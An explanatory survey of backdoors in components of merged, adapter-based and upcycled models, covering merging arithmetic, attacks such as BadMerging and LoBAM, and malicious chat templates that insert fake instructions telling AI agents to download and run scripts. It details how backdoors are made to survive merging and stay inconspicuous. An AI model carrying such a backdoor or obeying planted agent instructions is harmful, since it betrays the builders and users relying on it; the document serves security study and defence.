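# Backdoors in third-party components of merged, upcycled and adapter-based AI models

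## How models are assembled from third-party parts

An open AI model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. The files mostly contain weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights, and training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can afford. Developers therefore tend to start from a base model that a larger company has trained and released. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task, such as answering medical questions or writing Python code. Many publish their fine-tuned models, and other developers then combine several of these into one model.

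An assembled model is built from components, which are separately published sets of weights. The builder rarely knows much about who trained the components or on what data. This matters because weights can hide a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a set condition is met), and one bad component can carry its backdoor into the assembled model. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the builder joins the components. Merging blends the weights of several models into a single set. A LoRA adapter adds a small correction to an otherwise unchanged base model. Upcycling keeps layers from several models side by side and adds a router, a small network that sends each piece of text to some of those layers.

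### Where the parts come from

Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing models, the Hub. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in autumn 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million about a year earlier. According to the company's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026), it had 13 million users in 2025, and the numbers of users and models both nearly doubled.

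Many of the models on the Hub are derived from other models there. An undated table on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists the twenty publishers whose base models other people build on most often. Together, those base models have about 226,000 adapters and 167,000 full fine-tunes. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 94,320 of the adapters, Google's models for 38,865, and those of Black Forest Labs, an image-model company, for 37,779. The total number of adapters on the Hub must be higher, since the table covers only twenty publishers.

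Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters or quantizations (copies at lower numerical precision, which run on cheaper hardware). Chains of derivation can still be long. In their snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had a family of 147 models spanning five generations, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hub downloads to models at least two derivation steps from their origin. The page that describes a derived model is on average about half as long as its parent's.

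People assemble models this way mostly to save money. Training one model on medicine, law and code together requires all the data in one place and a lot of computing, and training for one job can damage performance on another. Keeping a separate model for each job avoids that damage but multiplies the storage needed. Merging the separate models into one requires no further training. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) note in *BadMerging* that Google, Microsoft and IBM have each proposed merging methods, and that a merge of several models trained for the same task once set a new record on that task.

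### Merging

Merging works between models that share an architecture and descend from the same base. Every weight in one model then has a counterpart in the others, and the builder can do arithmetic on them position by position. The starting point is the task vector, the record of what fine-tuning changed:

Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned model. The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of the task vectors:

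θ_merged = θ_pre + Σᵢ λᵢ Δθᵢ

The merging coefficient λᵢ, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much of the component's change is included, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. A toy model with three weights, fine-tuned by two different people, illustrates the common methods.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
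| Fine-tuned model B | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.1 |
| Task vector of A | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector of B | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Simple averaging (λ = 0.5) | 1.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Task arithmetic (λ = 0.3) | 1.24 | 2.12 | −1.0 |
| TIES (λ = 1) | 1.4 | 2.8 | −1.0 |

Simple averaging takes the mean of N models' weights, which gives each task vector a coefficient of 1/N, or one half with two models and one tenth with ten. Zhang and colleagues note that this method suits models from a single field.

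Task arithmetic uses one fixed coefficient however many models there are, typically 0.3. It does better when the models come from different fields.

With both methods, the changes to the second weight partly cancel because A lowered it and B raised it. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) tries to prevent this. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. Trimming sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, which here removes those in the third column. For each remaining weight, TIES then picks the dominant direction (upwards for the second weight, since 0.8 is larger than 0.4) and averages only the changes in that direction. It therefore keeps B's change to the second weight in full and discards A's. The table uses a coefficient of 1 to make this visible, but in practice 0.3 is common for TIES too.

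DARE (drop and rescale) randomly sets a fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero before adding the vectors together. It divides the remaining entries by 1 − p so that each entry keeps its expected value. With p = 0.5, A's task vector of (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) might become (1.2, 0, 0.2). DARE can drop entries because much of what fine-tuning changes is redundant, and with fewer nonzero entries, the vectors overlap less often.

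More elaborate methods learn the coefficients from data. AdaMerging, for instance, gives every layer of every component its own λ and adjusts them to maximise the merged model's confidence on unlabelled examples. A component's publisher does not choose its coefficients and usually cannot know them in advance.

### LoRA adapters

A fine-tuned copy of a large model is as big as the original, even if the fine-tuning changed little of substance. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids the full copy. The trainer freezes the base model and learns, for some of its weight matrices W, a compact update:

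ΔW = (α/r) BA

B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide one with r rows, and their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, usually small, and α is a constant that scales the update. Suppose W is 3 × 3, r is 1 and α is 2. Let B be the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.1, 0.2, 0). The rows of BA are then (0.1, 0.2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.4, 0), and the factor α/r doubles them all. The adapter stores six numbers instead of nine. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, it stores about 131,000 instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Files that small are easy to share, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes LoRA as the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned variants of language models.

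An adapter is effectively a compressed task vector. The user can keep it as a separate file and apply it while the model runs, or permanently add ΔW to W, after which the weights look like those of any other fine-tuned model.

Users can combine several adapters by summing them or by routing between them. If the user sums them, the layer computes Wx + Σᵢ λᵢ ΔWᵢ x for an input x, and every adapter acts on every token (a word or a fragment of one). In a mixture of LoRAs, a router computes a weight gᵢ(x) for each adapter from the input, and the layer computes Wx + Σᵢ gᵢ(x) ΔWᵢ x. Most of these weights are usually zero. Suppose the base model alone would output 10 at some position, one adapter would add 3 and another would subtract 1. Summing both adapters at full strength gives 12, while a router that picks a single adapter gives 13 or 9, depending on which it picks.

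A user can combine two adapters by adding their finished updates, which gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, or by adding the thin matrices first and then multiplying, which gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂). The second result contains two further terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither adapter had on its own.

It is hard to say how often people combine adapters. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 22.3% of requests to a commercial image-generation service used an adapter and only 1.6% used more than one. This suggests that requests with adapters usually use just one, though a single image service is weak evidence about language models. A popular adapter can also be used with many models, as five of the service's 874 adapters appeared with 18 or more different ones.

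An adapter fits only the base model it was made for, so one picked at random from the Hub is unlikely to work on a given base. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two model families, and found that only six worked on the base model the auditors had specified. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base, and a further 18% contained updates so close to zero that they did almost nothing. Many of the mismatched adapters would work on the right base, so these results show how often adapters fail for a user who doesn't check the base, not how many are broken. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) gathered only LoRAs made for one popular base, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, from the hundreds of thousands on the Hub. It then excluded any with no licence information, an unsuitable file format, unusual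 features or corrupt numbers. That left 958, all made by ordinary users, which was about ten times as many as any earlier merging study had used.

### Upcycling into a mixture of experts

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block mixes information between tokens and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP) then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward blocks per layer where an ordinary model has one. These are the experts. A router, or gating network, picks a few of them for each token, so the model can hold many more weights than it uses at any one moment. Kim, Na and colleagues, in *MOEVIL*, give the usual rule:

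G(h) = Softmax(TopK(W_g h))

y = Σᵢ G(h)ᵢ MLPᵢ(h)

The vector h represents the token, and the router's small matrix W_g turns it into one score per expert. TopK keeps the k highest scores and discards the others. Softmax converts the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k is 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27 and the other two get 0. If the first expert outputs 10 and the second outputs 0, the layer outputs 7.3. *Router Upcycling* (Ran, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that applies softmax before discarding any experts. With the same scores, this gives weights of 0.64 and 0.23, which no longer add up to 1.

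Upcycling means building a mixture-of-experts model from layers that are already trained, and it can be done in two ways. The first is to copy the feed-forward block of a single checkpoint into every expert slot, add a new router with random weights and continue training so that the copies diverge. Ran and colleagues copied the feed-forward blocks of a small Qwen model into eight identical experts per layer, with two active for each token, and trained the result on 100 billion tokens. They built their routers from the original model's attention heads instead of starting them at random, which raised the average benchmark score from 43.8 to 45.8. With either kind of router, all the experts come from the same checkpoint, so the builder has to trust only one supplier.

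The other procedure takes experts from several checkpoints, which may come from different third parties. People call the result a FrankenMoE, or the process MoErging. The best-known recipe, Branch-Train-Mix from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, trains copies of a model separately on different subjects and uses each copy's feed-forward blocks as experts. It averages the attention blocks and everything else, on the grounds that those layers specialise less. The new router starts out random, so the assembled model needs training on data from all the subjects before it can route inputs properly. The MergeKit software toolkit has a ready-made pipeline for building such models. Builders can retrain the whole model at this stage or freeze the experts and train only the router, which takes less compute and leaves the third-party feed-forward weights unchanged. A component's attention layers therefore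 enter an upcycled model as part of an average, much as in merging, while its feed-forward layers enter intact.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, dispense with training even for the router. In their method, DUME, the builder runs sample texts from each subject through the model once and records the vector that reaches the router for every token, along with the token's subject. Finding a router that predicts the subject from the vector is then a standard statistical problem, ridge regression, with an exact solution:

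W* = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the token vectors, the rows of Y mark their subjects, I is the identity matrix, and c is a positive constant that guarantees a unique answer. With one mathematics token (1, 0), one programming token (0, 1), and c = 1, the formula gives a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. DUME then rescales each column to length 1. A new token with the vector (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.9 for mathematics and 0.2 for programming, so DUME sends it to the mathematics expert.

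On one set of reasoning tasks, the assembled model averaged 104% of the separate experts' scores in their own subjects. Because XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over tokens, the builder can later subtract one subject's share and solve again. If the other layers were merged by plain averaging, this removes that subject's expert completely.

### The classical backdoor and its two measures

An attacker with access to the training data for a car's road-sign classifier could add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on them, each labelled as a speed-limit sign. The finished model would still recognise ordinary stop signs, because most of its training pictures were labelled correctly, but it would report a speed limit when it saw a stop sign with the sticker. The sticker is the trigger. In a language model, the trigger would be a word or phrase. Lelle traces attacks of this type to BadNets,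 a 2017 work by Gu and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues write the image with the trigger as

x ⊕ t = δ ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where x is the original image, δ holds the sticker's pattern, m is a mask with ones where the sticker sits and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A strip of three pixels (5, 5, 5) with the mask (0, 0, 1) and a sticker pixel of value 9 becomes (5, 5, 9). The attacker wants the model to label x correctly and x ⊕ t as the class of the attacker's choosing.

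Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. If the model reads 97 out of 100 stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, the rate is 97%. The test should exclude real speed-limit signs, because a model without a backdoor should give the same answer for those. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, since people are unlikely to adopt a sign reader that fails on ordinary signs.

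Lelle describes an adapter that sorts messages to a chatbot into harmless ones and attempts to hijack it. An honestly trained version had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, and it labelled 1 of 60 hijacking attempts (1.7%) harmless when they began with the trigger phrase. A poisoned version had the same clean accuracy but an attack success rate of 100%. A user who tried both on ordinary messages would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. Because honest models also make mistakes, an attack success rate means little without an honest model's score on the same test.

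All this assumes that the victim runs the poisoned model unchanged. Combining it with other models changes the attack's chance of success. When Zhang and colleagues merged models containing existing image backdoors, attack success fell below 20% in every case, because a small merging coefficient shrinks all of a model's changes, including those that carry the backdoor. In an upcycled model, the changes to a poisoned expert's feed-forward layers are not shrunk, but the expert acts only on the tokens that the router sends to it. However, Kim and colleagues found that an attacker can train the expert so that the router favours it on harmful requests.

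## What counts as a trojaned component

A component is trojaned if somebody has deliberately altered its weights and the alteration makes the model assembled from it misbehave as that person intended.

A backdoored model can fail the last condition. The image backdoors that faded when Zhang and colleagues merged the models were still dangerous to anyone who ran the original models alone. The same checkpoint could therefore be a trojaned component in one assembly and harmless in another, depending on the merging coefficient the builder gives it.

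The definition doesn't require a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors with triggers from safety alignment drift, a broad change in what a model refuses that needs no trigger. An attacker may want either or both. But drift also happens without an attacker. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples damaged the safety training of some models. A component that makes an assembled model less safe may therefore come from a careless publisher, and the weights alone rarely show whether the harm was intentional.

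### What the attacker controls and knows

Researchers studying these attacks usually assume that the attacker supplies one component and honest people supply the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The attacker could publish a model on a hub and advertise it as the best at its task. Or several companies could agree to pool models trained on their private data, and one of them could contribute a trojaned model. Either way, the attacker has to finish the component before the builder assembles the model, usually without knowing the other components, the merging method or the coefficients.

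An attacker can target a task that someone else's component performs. For example, the attacker contributes a model that classifies animals and everyday objects, and another party contributes a model that reads road signs. The attacker's trigger then makes the merged model read a 120 km/h sign as a stop sign.

Lelle sets out what an adapter's publisher can and cannot do. The publisher chooses the training data and method, can test the adapter as often as necessary before releasing it, and writes its description page. The publisher cannot change the base model, because users can check a public file against its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). The publisher also cannot change the user's software or insert text into a particular user's prompts.

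Somebody therefore has to deliver the trigger. This is easy in Lelle's example, a filter that reads messages from strangers, since anyone who knows the phrase can type it. With an assistant that only one company's staff can use, the attacker would need either a trigger that turns up in ordinary work or a way to plant the trigger in a document the assistant reads.

The user has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, knows what the adapter is supposed to do, and can run any test on it. The user does not have the training data, the trigger or any independent way to verify who made the adapter.

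Some attacks need more than one component. They require a stronger assumption than single-component attacks, because the attacker has to get all the components into the same model.

### Malicious code in model files

A model download often contains more than weights, and most known attacks on model users have exploited the other contents. When Microsoft introduced a scanner for backdoors in language models, it distinguished tampering with code from tampering with weights. Malicious code attacks the computer and can run as soon as someone loads the file. Poisoned weights change the model's output and do nothing else unless other software acts on that output. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a model that writes a well-formed request to use a tool has not yet used it. The software around the model may reject the request, carry it out or ask a person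 to approve it.

Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, is often used to deliver malicious code because a pickle file can run commands when a program opens it. The safetensors format prevents this, but a valid safetensors file can still contain a trojaned component. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the format does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself.

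Malicious chat templates are easy to confuse with backdoors in a model's weights. A chat template is a small program, distributed with a language model, that formats the conversation as input for the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that check the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it appears, add a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. To the user, this looks exactly like a backdoor with a trigger, but replacing the template removes it without changing the weights. Merging combines only weights, so the template reaches the merged model only if the builder also copies it.

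EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration, stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. This made little difference to the model's performance, and a separate program would have to extract the malware and run it. The model was not a trojaned component, because the hidden data was not part of what it had learned to do. Averaging its weights with another model's would also scramble those digits.

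### Poisoned data and shared training

Data poisoning, the method behind the stop-sign backdoor, is one way to make a trojaned component. An attacker who publishes components can poison their own training data, as in Lelle's experiments. An attacker can also plant misleading examples where an honest developer will collect them, so that the developer unknowingly trains and publishes a backdoored component.

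A component can also be trojaned without poisoned data. Tanveer directly edited the weights of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.78 billion parameters. Changing about 0.0002% of them, or roughly 5,600 numbers, was enough to make the model produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position compared. Eight prompts are too few to show that the model was unchanged in normal use. But because a backdoor can be added by editing weights, a clean training set cannot prove that a component is safe.

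Federated learning resembles merging more closely. In each round, a coordinator sends the current shared model to several participants, who train it on their own data and return only their changes. The coordinator then averages the changes. A malicious participant sees the shared model again in the next round, so they can check whether their backdoor survived the averaging and reinforce it if it didn't. Someone who publishes a component normally gets no such feedback.

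The defences also differ, since a coordinator can compare participants' changes round after round and exclude a suspicious participant. Even this can fail when honest participants train on poisoned data. Lelle cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues in which poisoned examples, spread among honest participants, made up less than 10% of the training data. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing defences missed it because they were designed to catch malicious participants.

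### Safety lost by accident

Merging can make a model unsafe without anyone attacking it. In *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues used several popular methods to merge safety-trained language models with specialist models that were less well aligned. The merged models acquired the specialists' skills, but also some of their willingness to answer harmful requests. The researchers then generated two sets of examples, one for safety and one for the specialist subjects, and used them to guide the merge. The resulting models did well on both.

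Later results suggest that the loss depends on which models are merged. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every possible pair of five task-specific models built on aligned base models. The ten merged models gave almost no harmful answers to a standard list of harmful requests.

Merging an aligned model with an unaligned one is riskier. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with its own base model in varying proportions. As the base model's share rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which suggests that merging had weakened the models' safeguards without adding dangerous knowledge.

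The paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the world, because anybody can already download the base model. That may be true of an attacker looking for an unsafe model, but the argument applies less well to a company that merges two models for a customer service chatbot and expects the result to refuse what the safer one refused.

None of these models was a trojaned component, since nobody had altered one to damage the merge. Accidental damage can be just as bad for the builder, but it is easier to find. It has no hidden trigger, so a test with ordinary harmful requests has a good chance of revealing it.

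### Hard cases

An expert that answers harmful requests when run alone still counts as trojaned if its publisher made it to corrupt the models that include it, as in the MOEVIL attack by Kim and colleagues. Concealment helps an attacker, but a builder who tests only the finished model will miss even an openly unsafe expert. An "uncensored" model does not count as trojaned if its publisher says plainly that it no longer refuses requests. The publisher altered it deliberately, but a builder who adds it gets what the description promised. The trojaned expert and the uncensored model could have very similar weights, and a scanner could not detect either publisher's intent.

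Two adapters may each behave well alone and do harm only when a user loads both, as in the Colluding LoRA attack. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' TrojanMerge attack, the source models refused harmful requests but the merged model answered them. If an attacker altered both parts for this purpose, both are trojaned components, even though each would pass an ordinary test. The definition therefore has to refer to the assembled model.

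An honest developer may also fine-tune a backdoored model and publish the result in good faith. If the backdoor survived, the new component is trojaned too, because somebody planted the behaviour, even if the uploader did not. The uploader's good reputation therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, which someone else may have planted several generations of models earlier. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, warn that reuse can spread hidden threats in this way. But Tanveer cautions against assuming, without testing, that a backdoor persists through further fine-tuning, merging or conversion.

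A model's owner may fingerprint it by training it to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, so that the owner can later prove where a copy came from. A fingerprint uses the same mechanism as a backdoor and may survive in a model that somebody assembles from the copy. It falls outside the definition only because the reply isn't misbehaviour. Microsoft found that its scanner may miss triggers of this sort, which is a security problem because an attacker could use the same mechanism to cause misbehaviour.

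### Incidents on public hubs

As of early December 2026, no one has documented an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a component on a public hub. The confirmed incidents involve malicious code, or instructions packaged alongside the weights.

Many published models have contained malicious code. Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog, which found it in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, describes PyTorch model files on the same site that ran system commands when loaded. The nullifAI incident on Hugging Face also involved pickle files.

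Düzgün's search, the largest recent one, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two had a Windows program for remotely controlling a computer attached after the weights, where model-loading software does not read. Their publisher later changed the chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked and started the program. The other three used templates to target AI agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). An identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads, was still available that day from Ollama, another model distribution site.

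The cases cited as evidence that weight-level backdoors are already in circulation do not show this. Verma and Patel's table of real-world cases lists malicious files, prompt injection, a hijacked software package and tampering through cloud container registries. The container registry entry comes closest because it refers to backdoored models, but it concerns a different distribution channel, and the table names no affected model or trigger. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada writes that such attacks have already happened in the wild, but the example is PoisonGPT, which researchers made as a demonstration. Mada also put backdoors into five open-weight models in an experiment, which shows that the attack is practical.

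Backdoor demonstrations appear on the Hub. In *MessagePack Trigger Backdoor PoC*, hacnho published an openly labelled model file in which hidden values change the output when a trigger appears. The scanning tool ModelScan skipped the file and reported no issues.

The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that public components are clean. Düzgün searched for suspicious templates and extra bytes but did not test what the weights do, so a backdoored checkpoint with a normal template would have passed. Microsoft did test weights for backdoors, but it used clean models and backdoors that its researchers had planted, so its experiments give no estimate of how many public components are backdoored.

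Attackers may also have had little reason to plant backdoors in weights. Malicious code can give them control of a computer as soon as someone opens the file. A backdoor in the weights benefits them only if someone deploys the model, the trigger reaches it, and they can use the resulting output.

Even a well-founded suspicion that a component is trojaned would be hard to confirm, because unusual wording can change an ordinary classifier's output without anyone having planned it. An investigator would need to find an input that reliably produces the behaviour and then show that somebody introduced the behaviour deliberately, and would probably have to do this without access to the training data.

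## Backdoors that survive weight merging

As mentioned earlier, ordinary backdoors tend to fade in a merge. Zhang and colleagues tested four existing attacks on image classifiers, merging each backdoored classifier with five honest models. Before merging, three of the attacks succeeded on every test image and the fourth on 89%. After merging, BadNets succeeded at most 5% of the time. The most persistent attack, Dynamic Backdoor, succeeded between 3% and 28% of the time, depending on the task and the merging method. (The paper's introduction gives 20% as the ceiling for older attacks, which is slightly too low for its own results.)

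Merging on its own removes a component's backdoor only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In the same experiments, BadMerging, an attack designed for merging, succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Later attacks need less computing power, and some work on language models.

### Why merging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose a merged model looks at a 120 km/h sign that carries the attacker's sticker. The model gives every class a score and picks the highest. Let the margin be the score for "stop sign" minus the score of the best competing class, so that the backdoor works whenever the margin is positive. As a rough approximation, the margin depends on the coefficient λ that the builder gives the attacker's task vector:

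margin = m₀ + λd

Here m₀ is the margin without the attacker's component, and d is how much the attacker's task vector adds to it at full strength. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | m₀ | d | Margin at λ = 1 | Margin at λ = 0.3 | Margin at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | −4 | 10 | 6 | −1 | −3 |
| Backdoor whose trigger already sways the base model | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

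An attacker who tests the component alone sees a margin of 6 in both cases. The ordinary backdoor stops working once λ falls below 0.4, so it fails at 0.3, the usual value in task arithmetic. It falls even further short when the builder averages ten models (λ = 0.1).

Merging scales down a component's intended skills by the same factor as its backdoor, yet merged models remain useful, probably because the base model already has some of those skills. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the base model classified 59% of ordinary images correctly before any fine-tuning, and merging by task arithmetic raised this to 77%. Where the base model is nearly right, a small change to its weights is enough. But the base model does not already associate an arbitrary sticker with stop signs, so an ordinary backdoor has to create the whole association.

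### How BadMerging works

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor would survive any coefficient between 0 and 1 if it worked at both ends of the range. They therefore first searched for a small image patch that pushes the unaltered base model towards the target class, then fine-tuned the component to put images with this patch in that class too.

Their models were all versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and class names into vectors and picks the class name whose vector lies closest to the image's. In the toy example, a margin that is positive at both ends is positive everywhere in between. CLIP is less tidy. As the coefficient changes, the vector of an image with the patch moves roughly along a line, but the region that belongs to a class has curved edges, and the line can leave the region and come back. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained the component on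 blended vectors:

F = p·V_adv(x ⊕ t) + (1 − p)·V_pre(x ⊕ t)

V_adv(x ⊕ t) is the vector that the attacker's model produces for an image with the patch, and V_pre(x ⊕ t) is the base model's vector for the same image. The number p changes at random during training, and the training procedure corrects the component whenever a blend F falls outside the target class. The blends imitate a range of merging coefficients, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the builder will choose.

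The attacker doesn't know the other components either, but this matters little. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.042 between task vectors for different tasks. The other task vectors therefore barely reinforce or oppose the attacker's, and the base model is a good substitute for the unknown mixture of other models. Giving the attacker the real task vectors in advance raised the success rate only from 98.1% to 100%.

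### On-task and off-task attacks

An on-task attack affects the task that the attacker's component performs, while an off-task attack affects the task of someone else's component, as in the earlier example of the misread road sign.

Off-task attacks are possible because merging researchers usually leave the text half of CLIP unchanged. The phrase "stop sign" therefore has the same vector in every component, and the attacker can steer patched images towards that vector without a road-sign model. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it. The attacker doesn't know the competing classes, so Zhang and colleagues used a large set of random class names in their place. If the patch moved an image closer to "stop sign" than to any of those names, the image was usually also closer to "stop sign" than to the real competing classes.

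The table shows percentage attack success rates for merges of six models. The attacker's component was trained on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The two older attacks were on-task. RegMean sets its coefficients layer by layer to keep the merged model's internal signals close to those of its components. Surgery adds a small correction module to a model made with AdaMerging.

| Merging method | BadNets | Dynamic Backdoor | BadMerging, on-task | BadMerging, off-task |
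|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 5.0 | 20.9 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| TIES | 2.0 | 12.9 | 99.3 | 90.3 |
| RegMean | 1.2 | 5.4 | 96.7 | 89.2 |
| AdaMerging | 3.8 | 28.3 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| Surgery | 1.3 | 16.0 | 99.2 | 90.8 |

The off-task column shows results for a hard target, one car model among 196. Many of the cars look alike and have similar names, so an image has to match the target very closely to be classified as that car. For target classes from four other tasks, including stop signs, off-task success ranged from 93% to almost 100%.

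The builder would have had little chance of noticing the backdoor through ordinary tests. With task arithmetic, a merge of clean models had an average accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 76.4% (on-task) and 76.6% (off-task) for merges with a trojaned component. One component could also carry fifteen backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, and their average success rate was still 96.5%.

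### Weaknesses that the base model already has

The patch was effective even without a malicious component. Zhang and colleagues tested it on merges of the five clean models, none of which specialised in CIFAR100, and it worked on 96% to 98% of CIFAR100 images. When the merge also included a clean CIFAR100 model, the patch worked on only 11% to 52%, apparently because that model helped the merged model recognise the images despite the patch. Much of the trojaned component's effect may therefore come from replacing the clean CIFAR100 model without providing that protection.

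Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, call such a trigger inherent because it exploits a weakness already in the base model before any attack. An injected trigger, such as the fixed pattern in BadNets, has no effect until someone trains a model to respond to it. When Pawlak and colleagues merged only clean models, injected triggers never worked but inherent ones often did. Rejecting every trojaned component therefore would not remove inherent triggers, and anyone can download the base model and search for them.

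How well an inherent trigger survives depends heavily on the clean models in the merge. Pawlak and colleagues repeated BadMerging with six models at a coefficient of 0.2, once with each model trained for a different task and once with all six trained for the same task. With different tasks, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time for both CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs. With the same task, success fell to 35% for CIFAR100 but only to 97% for ImageNet100. With ten models trained for the same task and a coefficient of 0.1, the rates were 27% for CIFAR100 and 84% for ImageNet100.

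Task vectors for the same task had cosine similarities between 0.54 and 0.56, compared with 0.042 for different tasks. Each clean CIFAR100 model therefore helps the merged model assign an image with the patch to its true class, and five or nine clean models have a stronger effect than one.

Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 90% success for same-task merges, far above the 27% that Pawlak and colleagues found. The two teams targeted different classes. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five sea and river mammals in CIFAR100 (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale), which may be harder for a model to separate than the aquarium fish that Zhang and colleagues used. The triggers may also have differed, because for same-task merges Zhang and colleagues designed the patch against a model already fine-tuned for the task instead of against the base model. Neither team tested which difference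 matters. Results also varied widely within the later study, where the standard deviation was 12 percentage points, so a single figure for same-task merges would be misleading.

### Isolating and enlarging the backdoor

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can retrain every weight in the model. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests attackers who have the resources to train only a LoRA adapter. Its experiments used a larger version of CLIP and merged one malicious model with five benign ones. With full fine-tuning, BadMerging succeeded 98.6% of the time on-task and 98.3% off-task. With LoRA, its success rate fell to 47–59% on-task and 30–42% off-task, depending on the adapter's rank.

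Yin and colleagues suspect that the adapters changed the weights too little. In the on-task setting, the fully fine-tuned malicious model was at a distance of 129 from the base model, measured as the square root of the summed squared weight changes, while the LoRA versions were at distances of 4 to 8. A merging coefficient then reduced these changes further.

Their solution was to train two models on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what both learned about the task and leaves mainly the changes that produce the backdoor. The attacker enlarges this difference and adds it to the clean model:

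θ_upload = θ_clean + s(θ_malicious − θ_clean), with s > 1

Suppose training raised a weight by 0.5 in the clean model and by 0.6 in the malicious one. With s = 3, the uploaded model's weight would be 0.8 above the base, which is the task's 0.5 plus three times the backdoor's 0.1. With simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, this scaling brought the backdoor's success rate back to between 95% and 100%.

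Enlarging the difference makes the malicious model easier to spot. Benign models in these tests lay about 62 from the base, while the largest factors put the malicious model up to 158 away, so a builder who compared distances could have picked it out. Yin and colleagues therefore choose a factor that keeps the distance inconspicuous. When they instead multiplied the whole malicious model by a constant, attack success fell almost to zero. But as they define it, this also multiplies the base weights, which would break almost any model, so the result doesn't prove that the attacker has to isolate the backdoor first.

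Pawlak and colleagues call the difference θ_backdoored − θ_clean a backdoor vector and treat it like any other task vector. Adding it to a clean model installs the backdoor, and a larger coefficient makes the attack stronger. Subtracting a backdoor vector can weaken a backdoor, and the defence based on this is one of the removal methods discussed later.

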